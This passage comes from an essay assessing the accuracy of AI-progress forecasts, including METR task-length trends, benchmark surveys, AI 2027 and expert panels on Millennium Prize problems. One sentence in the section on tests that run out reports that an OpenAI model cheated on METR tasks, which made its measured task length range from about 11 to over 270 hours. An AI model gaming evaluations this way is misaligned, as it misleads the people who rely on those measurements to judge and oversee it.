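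Economists who study long-run growth estimate much more uncertainty than this. Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Prediction*, designed ranges for average growth over 10 to 75 years that allow the underlying average to drift. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, estimated that world GDP per head will grow by a median of 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. That standard deviation is four times the 0.27 points above, though the comparison is rough because it applies US volatility to the world. GDP per head in 2100 would be 6.5 times its 2010 level with growth at the median, 2.4 times with growth one standard deviation lower, and 17 times with growth one standard deviation higher.

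Ranges of this width can be accurate. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* tested several methods, including Müller and Watson's, on historical data from many countries at horizons of up to 50 years. For growth in GDP per head, inflation and labour productivity, several models' 68% ranges contained about 68% of outcomes in the median country, but that share varied considerably between countries. AI forecasters have only one history to forecast, and it might resemble that of a country where the ranges did badly.

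### METR's changing estimates

The best-known trend in AI capabilities is the growth of METR's task lengths. METR's estimate of the growth rate rose sharply over 2025 and 2026, partly because AI improved faster and partly because METR changed the measure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the test set from 170 to 228 tasks and gave these doubling times. The last column shows the growth over three years at the version 1.1 rate.

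| Systems included | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 on | 196 days | 196 days | about 48 times |
| From 2023 on | 165 days | 131 days | about 330 times |
| From 2024 on | 109 days | 89 days | about 5,000 times |

The version 1.1 figure from 2019 on still relies on version 1.0 results for the systems released before 2023.

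The starting year matters far more than the version of the test. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a task length of 5.3 hours on version 1.1. Three years of growth at the slowest rate in the table would bring that to about 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks. The fastest rate would bring it to 27,000 hours, or more than 13 working years.

The dates differ much less than the levels do. Claude Opus 4.5 is 4.9 doublings short of completing tasks that take a person a month, or 160 hours. AI agents would reach that point around July 2028 at the slowest rate and around February 2027 at the fastest. Forecasts that differ a hundredfold on the level in three years' time therefore differ by less than a year and a half on this date.

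Farmer and Lafond's formula doesn't determine which rate to use. They found that forecasts improved with a longer history, up to the 16 years they could test on a reasonable number of technologies, as we'd expect if trends were stable. That is a reason to use the data from 2019 on. But if progress in AI really did speed up in 2024, the older data describe a trend that has ended, and only about three years of data remain. The formula is least reliable with so few data, because K also has to be estimated. When the forecaster estimates K from the same m changes, the expected squared error, relative to the estimated K², increases by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 2 when m is 5, and the expected squared error has no finite value when m is 3.

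Part of the faster trend may be an artefact of the measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling in human time adds equally to the difficulty for AI. Tasks hardly got harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes, but difficulty rose almost steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 was at about 3.5 minutes in 2023, so some of the fast growth since then may come from crossing this easy range. But growth was also fast above 30 minutes. Task length rose from 1 hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, doubling about every 100 days.

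The doubling time depends little on how METR estimates human completion times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could change the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This would shift the whole trend line up or down by 1.2 doublings without changing its slope, so forecast dates would move by about five months at a doubling time of 131 days. The slope could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but this possible bias remains untested.

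### Tests that run out

Farmer and Lafond measured progress in dollars, which have no upper limit and no lower limit except zero. AI tests usually have an upper limit. A score can't go above 100%, and a set of tasks can't measure a system that completes nearly all of them. Small choices have large effects near that limit.

METR (2026) illustrated this with Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated task length was 12 hours. METR estimates task length by fitting a curve to an agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths. When it changed the data so that the agent passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours, even though performance had improved, because the fitted curve became steeper. Removing the publicly available tasks cut the original estimate by 40%, to 7.2 hours. The largest source of uncertainty was the selection of tasks, which often makes the estimates uncertain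 by a factor of 2 in both directions.

Errors of this size matter more for a forecast than for the measurement. Farmer and Lafond's method estimates drift from only the first and last values in the record, so an error in the last value affects both the forecast's starting point and its rate. If today's figure is one doubling too high and the record covers two years, the rate is half a doubling a year too high, and a forecast for three years ahead will be 2.5 doublings too high. METR reduces the problem by fitting a line through many systems, but errors in the measurements of the most recent systems still affect the slope.

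By 2026 METR had too few long tasks to measure the newest systems reliably. *METR's Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person that long. Cheating made measurement even harder. METR could not give a robust task length for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The highest and lowest figures are at least 4.6 doublings apart. The typical error of a ten-year forecast in the invented example was 2.7 doublings, so in this case we knew less about the present level than the formula would let us know about the level ten years ahead. More recently, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues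 (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Forecasters can then be left with questions that nobody can resolve. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest task length at the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. She extended the trend from the 5 hours of Claude Opus 4.5 and raised the result slightly in case progress had sped up. Seven weeks later, after the 12-hour result for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, guessed that the figure would be over 100 hours if it could be measured, but doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure it. The new guess was two doublings above her original median, while her 80th percentile had been only 0.7 doublings above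 it.

Even accurate test scores may be a poor guide to work outside the tests. METR says its tasks are cleaner than real jobs. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from test scores with the lengths that OpenAI and Google observed in their research work, at an 80% success rate. The extrapolated figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's, a gap of about five doublings. Part of that gap arises because the companies' research tasks are messier and depend on more context than the test tasks. But a planner who wants to know how much work AI can take over needs a forecast of the real-world figure, and the error formula covers only noise in the test trend.

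### Breaks in the trend

Farmer and Lafond's data include several clear breaks in technology trends, so their hindcast errors already reflect ordinary breaks, and the method still worked. This is a good reason not to dismiss extrapolation just because a trend might change. It is less reassuring for AI, where progress may feed on itself. Unlike cheaper polystyrene, which doesn't help chemists find cheaper ways to make it, better AI systems can help researchers build better ones.

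There are signs that AI has started to speed up its own development. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. It put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times and found that most of the acceleration is probably due to AI doing research. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

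If the pace of growth in the invented example doubled on the day of the forecast, that break alone would make the forecast 3 doublings too low after three years. The formula gives a typical error of 1.1 doublings at that horizon, so a forecaster who trusted it would consider such a miss very unlikely. In much the same way, the unemployment of 2009 looked impossible under the New York Fed's error ranges, which were based on calm years.

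A forecast can also go wrong because its assumed rate was wrong from the start. Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" forecast used the human brain and other biological quantities as guides to estimate when people would be able to afford enough computation to train an AI system that could transform the economy. One input was algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. The forecast assumed an improvement of about 30% a year. Later estimates for language models are about 200% a year, which would mean that a given result needs a third as much computation as the year before.

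The assumed efficiency growth of 30% a year and the estimated 200% differ by 1.2 doublings a year, so after five years the two levels of efficiency differ by a factor of about 65. Progress that takes five years at 200% would take 21 years at 30%. The overall forecast was less wrong than that, because it also depended on hardware prices and company spending. The 200% is also an estimate, and it may not apply to every kind of AI system. But a typical error calculated from year-to-year noise would have been too small to cover the gap. With K = 0.5 and five yearly changes, the standard error of the drift is 0.22 doublings a year, less than a fifth of the gap.

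## How accurate have scored forecasts about AI been?

The error formula for trends estimates how large an error to expect if progress stays about as noisy as it was. Several groups have also measured errors directly by comparing dated AI forecasts with what happened. These forecasts looked between a few months and five and a half years ahead. The longest list has 69 forecasts, so these records are far smaller than the macroeconomic ones.

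### AI test scores one year ahead

The AI Digest survey has the fullest record at a one-year horizon. Respondents forecast the best score any AI system would reach by the end of 2025 on FrontierMath and four other tests. RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that human experts get 1. SWE-bench Verified involves fixing real Python software, Cybench uses tasks from hacking competitions, and OSWorld tests simple computer chores, such as adding page numbers to a document. The last two columns of the table compare the error of the median forecast with that of a no-change rule.

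| Test | Score at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | Error | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 | +0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | +9.2 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 | +47 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 | +48.1 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 | +16.7 |

On the four tests scored in percent, the median forecasts missed by an average of 10 percentage points, compared with 30 for assuming no change. That is a good result, though a forecast that extended the past trend would be harder to beat. FrontierMath had almost no trend to extend, because it was only about a month old when OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24%.

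Luck also helped make the survey's median FrontierMath forecast nearly exact. According to Epoch AI, the median of forecasts made before OpenAI announced o3 was about 30% below the eventual score, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% above it. The overall median fell between the two.

The largest miss was on Cybench. Epoch AI read a few dozen respondents' explanations and suggests two causes. Some respondents didn't extend the existing trend, and others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, partly because respondents expected companies to tune their models for a test they all advertise. *AI 2027* also overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score, predicting 85% by mid-2025 when the best actual score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's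 *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

Data revisions can change the measured error of AI forecasts, as they do for GDP forecasts. Epoch AI first put the OSWorld outcome at 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast error. The test's maintainers had also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting score and the outcome come from partly different tests.

Respondents could add 80% ranges to their forecasts. Across the five tests, 81% of the 684 valid ranges contained the outcome, from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. Respondents were about as uncertain as they should have been, at least about test scores in that year.

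### Revenue, public concern and productivity

Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory did worse. The median forecast of AI company revenue was $16 billion, about half the actual figure, partly because the survey gave respondents old data. Its starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given $21.8 billion from the correct starting point, so the old data account for roughly 40% of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, which few respondents expected.

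Epoch AI also considered whether respondents had confused annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) with revenue for the whole year. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and two to full-year revenue, so this confusion probably wasn't the main cause.

Respondents erred in the other direction on public concern, overestimating it. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The actual share was about 0.6%, up from 0.45% for most of 2024. The median forecast missed by 1.4 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by only about 0.2.

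*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than almost anyone else expected. Its forecast of $18 billion for OpenAI's revenue was close to the actual figure of about $20 billion. It also predicted that OpenAI's valuation would reach $500 billion in June 2025, but that happened in October.

The AI Futures Project also predicted how much AI would speed up AI research, which is hard to score because nobody has a good measurement of it. In a randomised trial by METR, open-source developers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. In a later survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median answer was that AI doubled their coding speed. The AI Futures Project judged that the actual speedup was behind its prediction, mostly because it had come to think it overestimated how much AI was already helping when the scenario came out.

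### Measuring pace instead of error

The AI Futures Project expressed each prediction in the scenario as a pace so that it could combine predictions about different quantities. The pace is 1 if events kept to the scenario's schedule and 0.5 if they moved half as fast. For example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025, and the scenario predicted that it would reach $500 billion about two months later. It took about six months, a pace of roughly one third.

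The overall pace for 2025 was about 65%, but this figure depends on how the individual results are weighted. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule, and the predictions were grouped into categories so that computing power would not dominate. A plain average of the 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The reason for the grouping is sensible, and it gives the least flattering of the three figures, but it would be more convincing if the weighting had been fixed in April 2025.

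The choice of forecast matters as much as the weighting. METR's task lengths grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the originally published graph. The two figures differ because the graph contained an error. Readers in April 2025 saw the graph, so 0.66 is the fairer score for the public forecast.

The scenario also ran somewhat faster than its authors expected. It had AI matching the best human programmers in March 2027, but their forecasts from the same month as the scenario had a rough median of 2028 for that milestone, according to Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of public predictions. This difference accounts for some of the gap between 65% and 100%.

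The authors judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on schedule. AI agents struggled to gain widespread use, as the scenario predicted. But the scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and the authors now estimate zero to two months. They also admit that some passages were already true when they wrote them.

Ajeya Cotra found an error in the opposite direction when she reviewed her forecasts for 2026. In January, she listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. She published her verdicts in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

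| Area | 80% task | Verdict | 20% task | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Not yet | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | Not yet |
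| Game design | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Done in spirit |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead. A rough check supports her, but only if the journal paper counts as a success. Her probabilities imply five successes by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August if successes arrive evenly. About four had occurred by then, or three without the journal paper, which she calls ambiguous because AI agents may not yet explain their results well enough to write one.

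She had two AI models, Fable and Sol, do much of the scoring, and Fable scored the party and the film higher than Sol did. She also notes that she chose tasks that are easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

Cotra's errors for 2025 had been nearly the reverse. In the AI Digest survey, she overestimated almost every test score and forecast revenue of $17 billion when the actual figure was $30.5 billion, according to a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence. She still came third of the 421 respondents. Lowering her 2026 forecasts to correct for her 2025 overestimates of test scores would have made them worse.

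### Three to five years ahead

The least accurate forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons, as well as superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known.

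The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the eventual outcome of four AI questions. MATH is a set of school competition problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and QuALITY is a test of reading long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
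| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A 2.3% forecast for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.95, and an 8.6% forecast has a score of 0.84, while always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25. Both groups made their forecasts before ChatGPT was released and expected much slower progress than occurred.

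General pessimism about technology doesn't explain this, because the same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. That result applies mainly to subjects other than AI, because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and a prediction of no change is hard to beat on such questions.

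Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Macroeconomic forecasters gain far less from averaging, so the tournament participants' errors must have been more varied. But most participants underestimated AI progress, and a median can't correct an error that most of them share. The participants who scored best on the 38 questions did not hold distinctive views on the long-term risks.

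The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 did better over a longer horizon. About six and a half years later, Levermore checked 32 narrow tasks from the survey, such as writing a hit song or playing a random computer game. He judged that AI had achieved 10 of them, with a plausible range of 7 to 15. The researchers' answers had implied about 9, so they were nearly right about the overall pace.

They were worse at predicting which tasks AI would achieve first. Someone who knew only that AI would achieve 10 of the 32 tasks, and gave each a probability of 31%, would have had a Brier score of 0.21. The researchers' score of 0.19 is about a tenth better. It is also much better than the 0.31 that Levermore got by randomly shuffling their forecast dates among the tasks, so they knew something about the order. AI moved faster than they expected in writing text and code, and slower in games and robotics.

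These figures depend on one person's judgement of what was "feasible", which the survey defined as something a leading laboratory could do within a year if it chose. They also depend on the wording of the question. When asked for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of writing a top-forty song, researchers gave a median answer of ten years away. When asked for the probability within ten years, they gave a median of 27.5%. Levermore scored only the first kind of question, and the researchers might have scored differently on the second.

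### The Millennium Prize question

The largest running effort to collect expert forecasts about AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. In its second survey, from August to September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven mathematical problems, and mathematicians had solved only one since the institute announced the prizes in 2000. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median probabilities of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

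On 20 November 2026, 14 months after the survey closed, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's AI model Claude. He wrote it in Lean, which checks every logical step, and the Lean community verified it the next day, as MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* reports.

The proof doesn't automatically settle the question. Under the resolution rule in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the answer is yes if there are credible reports by the Clay Institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. Help counts as substantial only if most of a panel of five specialist mathematicians agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced it without AI. Without credible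 reports, the answer is no.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has called the proof historic but is withholding the prize until mathematicians understand and broadly accept it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). Under the institute's *Millennium Prize Rules*, at least two years must also pass after publication, so it can't pay before late 2028. But the forecasters' question is about whether the problem is solved, so a statement from the institute that it is would be enough for a yes. For the question's earliest date, the institute has until the end of 2027 to make that statement. Yes is much more likely than no.

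| Date in the question | Median probability | Brier score if yes | Brier score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

If the answer is yes for 2027, it is also yes for the later dates, so the table describes one test of the experts rather than three. The experts' forecasts also varied widely around the medians. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

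Some of the lower forecasts relied on the two-year wait, which these experts thought made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible, but the wait applies to the prize, not the solution. Others relied on the base rate of one solution in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one new solution would be about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The experts' medians for 2027 and 2030 are close to what we would get by assuming that solutions kept arriving at the old rate and that AI helped with every new one. They would have been reasonable forecasts if AI had not changed the pace.

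Experts who gave higher probabilities often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind, who said the company was within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Experts who gave lower probabilities mostly left the statement out or dismissed it as corporate talk. One of them cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems. OpenAI announced a solution to Navier–Stokes in September 2026, and MathWorld reports that the Clay Institute described the problem as "apparently" settled. The head of DeepMind was wrong about which company would solve it and a couple of months too early, but he was much closer than the institute's president.

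A stricter resolution rule can leave a similar question open for years. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The 17 forecasters' median date was December 2035, and the Riemann proof doesn't resolve the question.

LEAP doesn't seem to have published any accuracy results yet. It could already score one question, since its first survey asked for the best FrontierMath score on 1 January 2026, and Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025 was 40.7%. The next outcomes will be for 2027, when the experts' median forecasts are that AI will use 4% of US electricity, up from an estimated 1% in 2024, and that drugs discovered with AI will make up 1.6% of sales of newly approved drugs. These questions will test forecasts of economic effects, which the existing records hardly cover. The Forecasting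 Research Institute plans to continue the monthly surveys through 2028. It has already dropped a question about AI in school lessons because forecasters understood it in opposite ways.

### Hits and misses without probabilities

Many public forecasts about AI say that something will happen without giving a probability. The State of AI Report (2026) has the longest record of such forecasts. It grades 69 of its own, made from 2018 to 2025, as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partial hits count as half. The ten forecasts made in 2025 produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses, the lowest share of full hits in any year so far.

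The forecasters argue that most of their forecasts concern unusual events, so a coin flip is the wrong comparison. They may be right, but that depends on probabilities that nobody recorded. If each event had a 20% chance, we'd expect about 14 hits out of 69, and the actual 33 would be remarkable. If each had a 60% chance, we'd expect about 41, and the record would be poor.

Many of the wrong forecasts were for events that happened later than predicted. One forecast from 2018 was that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. It took about four years. With half credit, the industry forecasts scored 75%, and the investment and geopolitics forecasts each scored 38%. But only four investment forecasts were graded, so changing one miss to a hit would raise that score to 63%.

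Taylor graded 12 public predictions about 2025 made since 2023, one of them her own. Nine were too ambitious, including one that an AI agent would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. One was partly right, and one, by the sceptic Gary Marcus, was fully correct. Taylor's own was the only one that underestimated AI.

One of the nine forecasts was a 60% probability that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so its Brier score is 0.36. The experts' 10% for 2027 will score 0.81, which is worse, if the answer is yes. A forecast that is wrong about the timing by a year can therefore score better than a low probability for something that happens.

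### Which way the errors ran

Whether forecasters overestimated or underestimated AI depended largely on who they were. The table leaves out the State of AI Report because its forecasts cover too many subjects to sort this way.

| Record | Who forecast | Longest horizon | AI's abilities | Economic and social effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey | Newsletter readers, half of whom expected human-level machines by 2030 | 1 year | Close, with errors both ways | Revenue too low, public concern too high |
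| *AI 2027* | The scenario's authors | 9 months | Mostly too high | Revenue slightly too low, valuation too high |
| Cotra for 2026 | One AI forecaster | 7 months so far | Somewhat too low | Not yet due |
| Predictions graded by Taylor | People who made notable public claims | 2 years | Mostly too high | Too high |
| Persuasion tournament | Superforecasters and experts | 3 years | Far too low | None reported |
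| LEAP's Millennium question | 277 experts | 14 months so far | Too low | None scored |
| 2016 survey | AI researchers | 5.5 years | About right | None scored |

People who followed AI closely and expected it to advance quickly tended to be slightly too optimistic about 2025. Panels chosen for general forecasting skill or broad expertise were too pessimistic by a much wider margin. Errors also differed by year. Cotra's forecasts were too high on most tests in 2025 and too low in 2026, when METR and others think progress sped up.

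Forecasts of test scores look better than forecasts of economic and social effects, but the evidence comes mainly from the AI Digest survey. Compared with the no-change rule's error, the median forecast's error was about a third as large on the four percentage-scored tests, a little over half as large on revenue, and about eight times as large on public concern. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from on real-world effects, which is plausible and would explain why they started from an outdated revenue figure. But this comparison covers only two economic and social quantities in one year. The tournament's participants were also badly wrong about test scores, so test scores may be easier to forecast only for well-informed forecasters at short horizons.

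### How much weight the records can bear

Each of these records includes few independent questions. Epoch AI notes that scores on the AI Digest survey's five tests tend to move together, perhaps because they reflect one underlying ability. In effect, the survey tested a single forecast of how fast AI would improve in 2025, and that forecast was reasonably accurate.

In the tournament, the superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000, and we'd have to conclude that the superforecasters had badly misjudged AI. If all four depended on a single development, such as large language models improving faster than expected, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, or 1 in 43. A 1-in-43 result is still poor, but good forecasters who answer many questions will occasionally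 have one like it. The actual degree of dependence is somewhere in between, but four questions are too few to estimate it.

Forecasters graded themselves in three of the records: *AI 2027*, Cotra's and the State of AI Report. Self-grading isn't always lenient. *AI 2027* chose the weighting that made its forecasts look worst, and Cotra judged her own forecasts too cautious. But the forecasters had to decide how to treat partial hits, unclear verdicts and weights, and these choices often change the score more than the forecasting errors do. If the State of AI Report counted every partial hit as a full one, its score would rise from 48% to 67%. Publishing a reason for each verdict, as that report does, at least lets readers dispute particular grades.

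The choice of what to forecast also affects every record. Taylor points out that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to believe that AI will be impressive, so her collection would lean towards overestimates even if the average AI researcher were well calibrated. The State of AI Report deliberately avoids safe predictions. Levermore could score only the tasks that the 2016 survey asked about. Forecasters whose predictions went badly are probably also less likely to publish their scores, because they have little reason to.

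## What can be checked before a long-range forecast resolves?

The longest of the scored AI forecasts looked five and a half years ahead. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive may not resolve for decades, and if AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to score forecasts of it. Before a forecast resolves, readers can still check whether the forecaster's numbers change in a sensible way and whether the forecaster does well on questions that resolve sooner. These checks don't measure the long-range forecast's error, but they can sometimes show that a forecaster is ignoring available information.

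### Predictable revisions

A forecaster who gives AI a 20% chance of reaching some milestone by 2040, but expects to say 30% a year from now, is being incoherent, because any reason to expect 30% next year is a reason to say 30% today. Forecasters who use all their information still change their minds, but they can't know in advance which way. For example, they might see a one in four chance of news that would raise the probability to 50%, and a three in four chance of news that would lower it to 10%. The average is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10%, which is today's 20%.

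*Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) gives a test of whether forecasters use all the information in their own past forecasts. If they do, each revision (the change from one forecast of an event to the next) is uncorrelated with the earlier ones. We can check this before the outcome is known by multiplying each revision by the one before it. Over many forecasts, these products average zero if the forecaster uses all that information.

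A forecaster who says 20%, 26%, 30% and then 33% has made revisions of +6, +4 and +3 points, and the products of consecutive revisions are +24 and +12. Positive products suggest that the forecaster absorbs news too slowly. Forecasts of 20%, 26%, 22% and then 25% give products of −24 and −12, which suggests overreaction.

Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices and found a positive correlation in 50 of the 51 tests. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) had already examined about 1,200 revisions made between 1978 and 1982. They concluded that forecasters processed new information slowly and seemed averse to large, rapid changes.

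Stated uncertainty can also be checked, because it should shrink on average as the resolution date approaches. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2024), in *An Investigation into the Uncertainty Revision Process of Professional Forecasters*, found that macroeconomic forecasters' uncertainty does shrink this way.

### Revisions to AI timelines

In summer 2025, LEAP asked its panelists to assign probabilities to ten levels of impact AI could have on society by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. LEAP repeated the question in April and May 2026. The table gives the average expected level among people who answered both times, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters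 Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

All three groups' forecasts rose, but not every participant's did. Among those who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one level, and 74% stayed within one level.

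Other AI timelines have moved the same way, including the date by which surveyed AI researchers expect machines to outperform people at every task. The blogger Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top forecasters have underestimated AI every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution in September. The pattern does not look reliable, though, because the scored records for 2025 include many overestimates. Correcting for it by expecting faster progress would have made some of those forecasts worse.

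The LEAP revision isn't enough to show whether the panelists are efficient, because Nordhaus's test compares each revision with the one before, and two surveys produce only one revision. Having 264 experts and superforecasters doesn't help much, because they all saw the same news. If AI progressed faster than people expected between the two surveys, well-informed panelists should have revised upwards together.

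A longer run in one direction would still be weak evidence. When an efficient forecaster's revisions are equally likely to go up or down, three in a row go the same way a quarter of the time. Long runs can be normal for an event that hasn't happened yet. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, regardless of what has happened before. The expected wait is always 20 years, so each year without AGI moves the expected date one year later. A forecaster who knew this would postpone the date ten years in a row about 60% of the time, and each forecast would be correct. In the year AGI arrived, the date would move 19 years earlier, so the average revision is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 19, or zero.

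The rule also applies to averages and probabilities, but a median can drift predictably even when the forecaster makes no mistake. The survey dates for AI outperforming people are medians, so Nordhaus's test fits them less well than it fits LEAP's average levels.

The standard error of a correlation is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of pairs, so we'd need about 33 pairs of successive revisions to distinguish a correlation of 0.35 from zero. A yearly survey would take more than three decades to produce that many. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) proposed pooling revisions across many events for this reason. LEAP could do the same if it repeated more of its questions, but the gain would be limited because a single AI breakthrough can move most of the answers at once.

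The difference between the groups may prove more informative than the overall rise. Superforecasters revised their forecasts almost twice as much as experts did, and the gap between the groups shrank from 0.36 levels to 0.17. If superforecasters keep moving to where experts were a year earlier, their revisions are predictable and they could have made them sooner, but one revision isn't enough to show that pattern either.

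Part of the error in some forecasts is visible before they resolve. In the same 2026 survey, LEAP asked people to predict the longest task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The median answer was 3.4 hours for experts and 3 hours for the public. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Later results can't lower that record, so the public's median was already too low with more than seven months left in the year.

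### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

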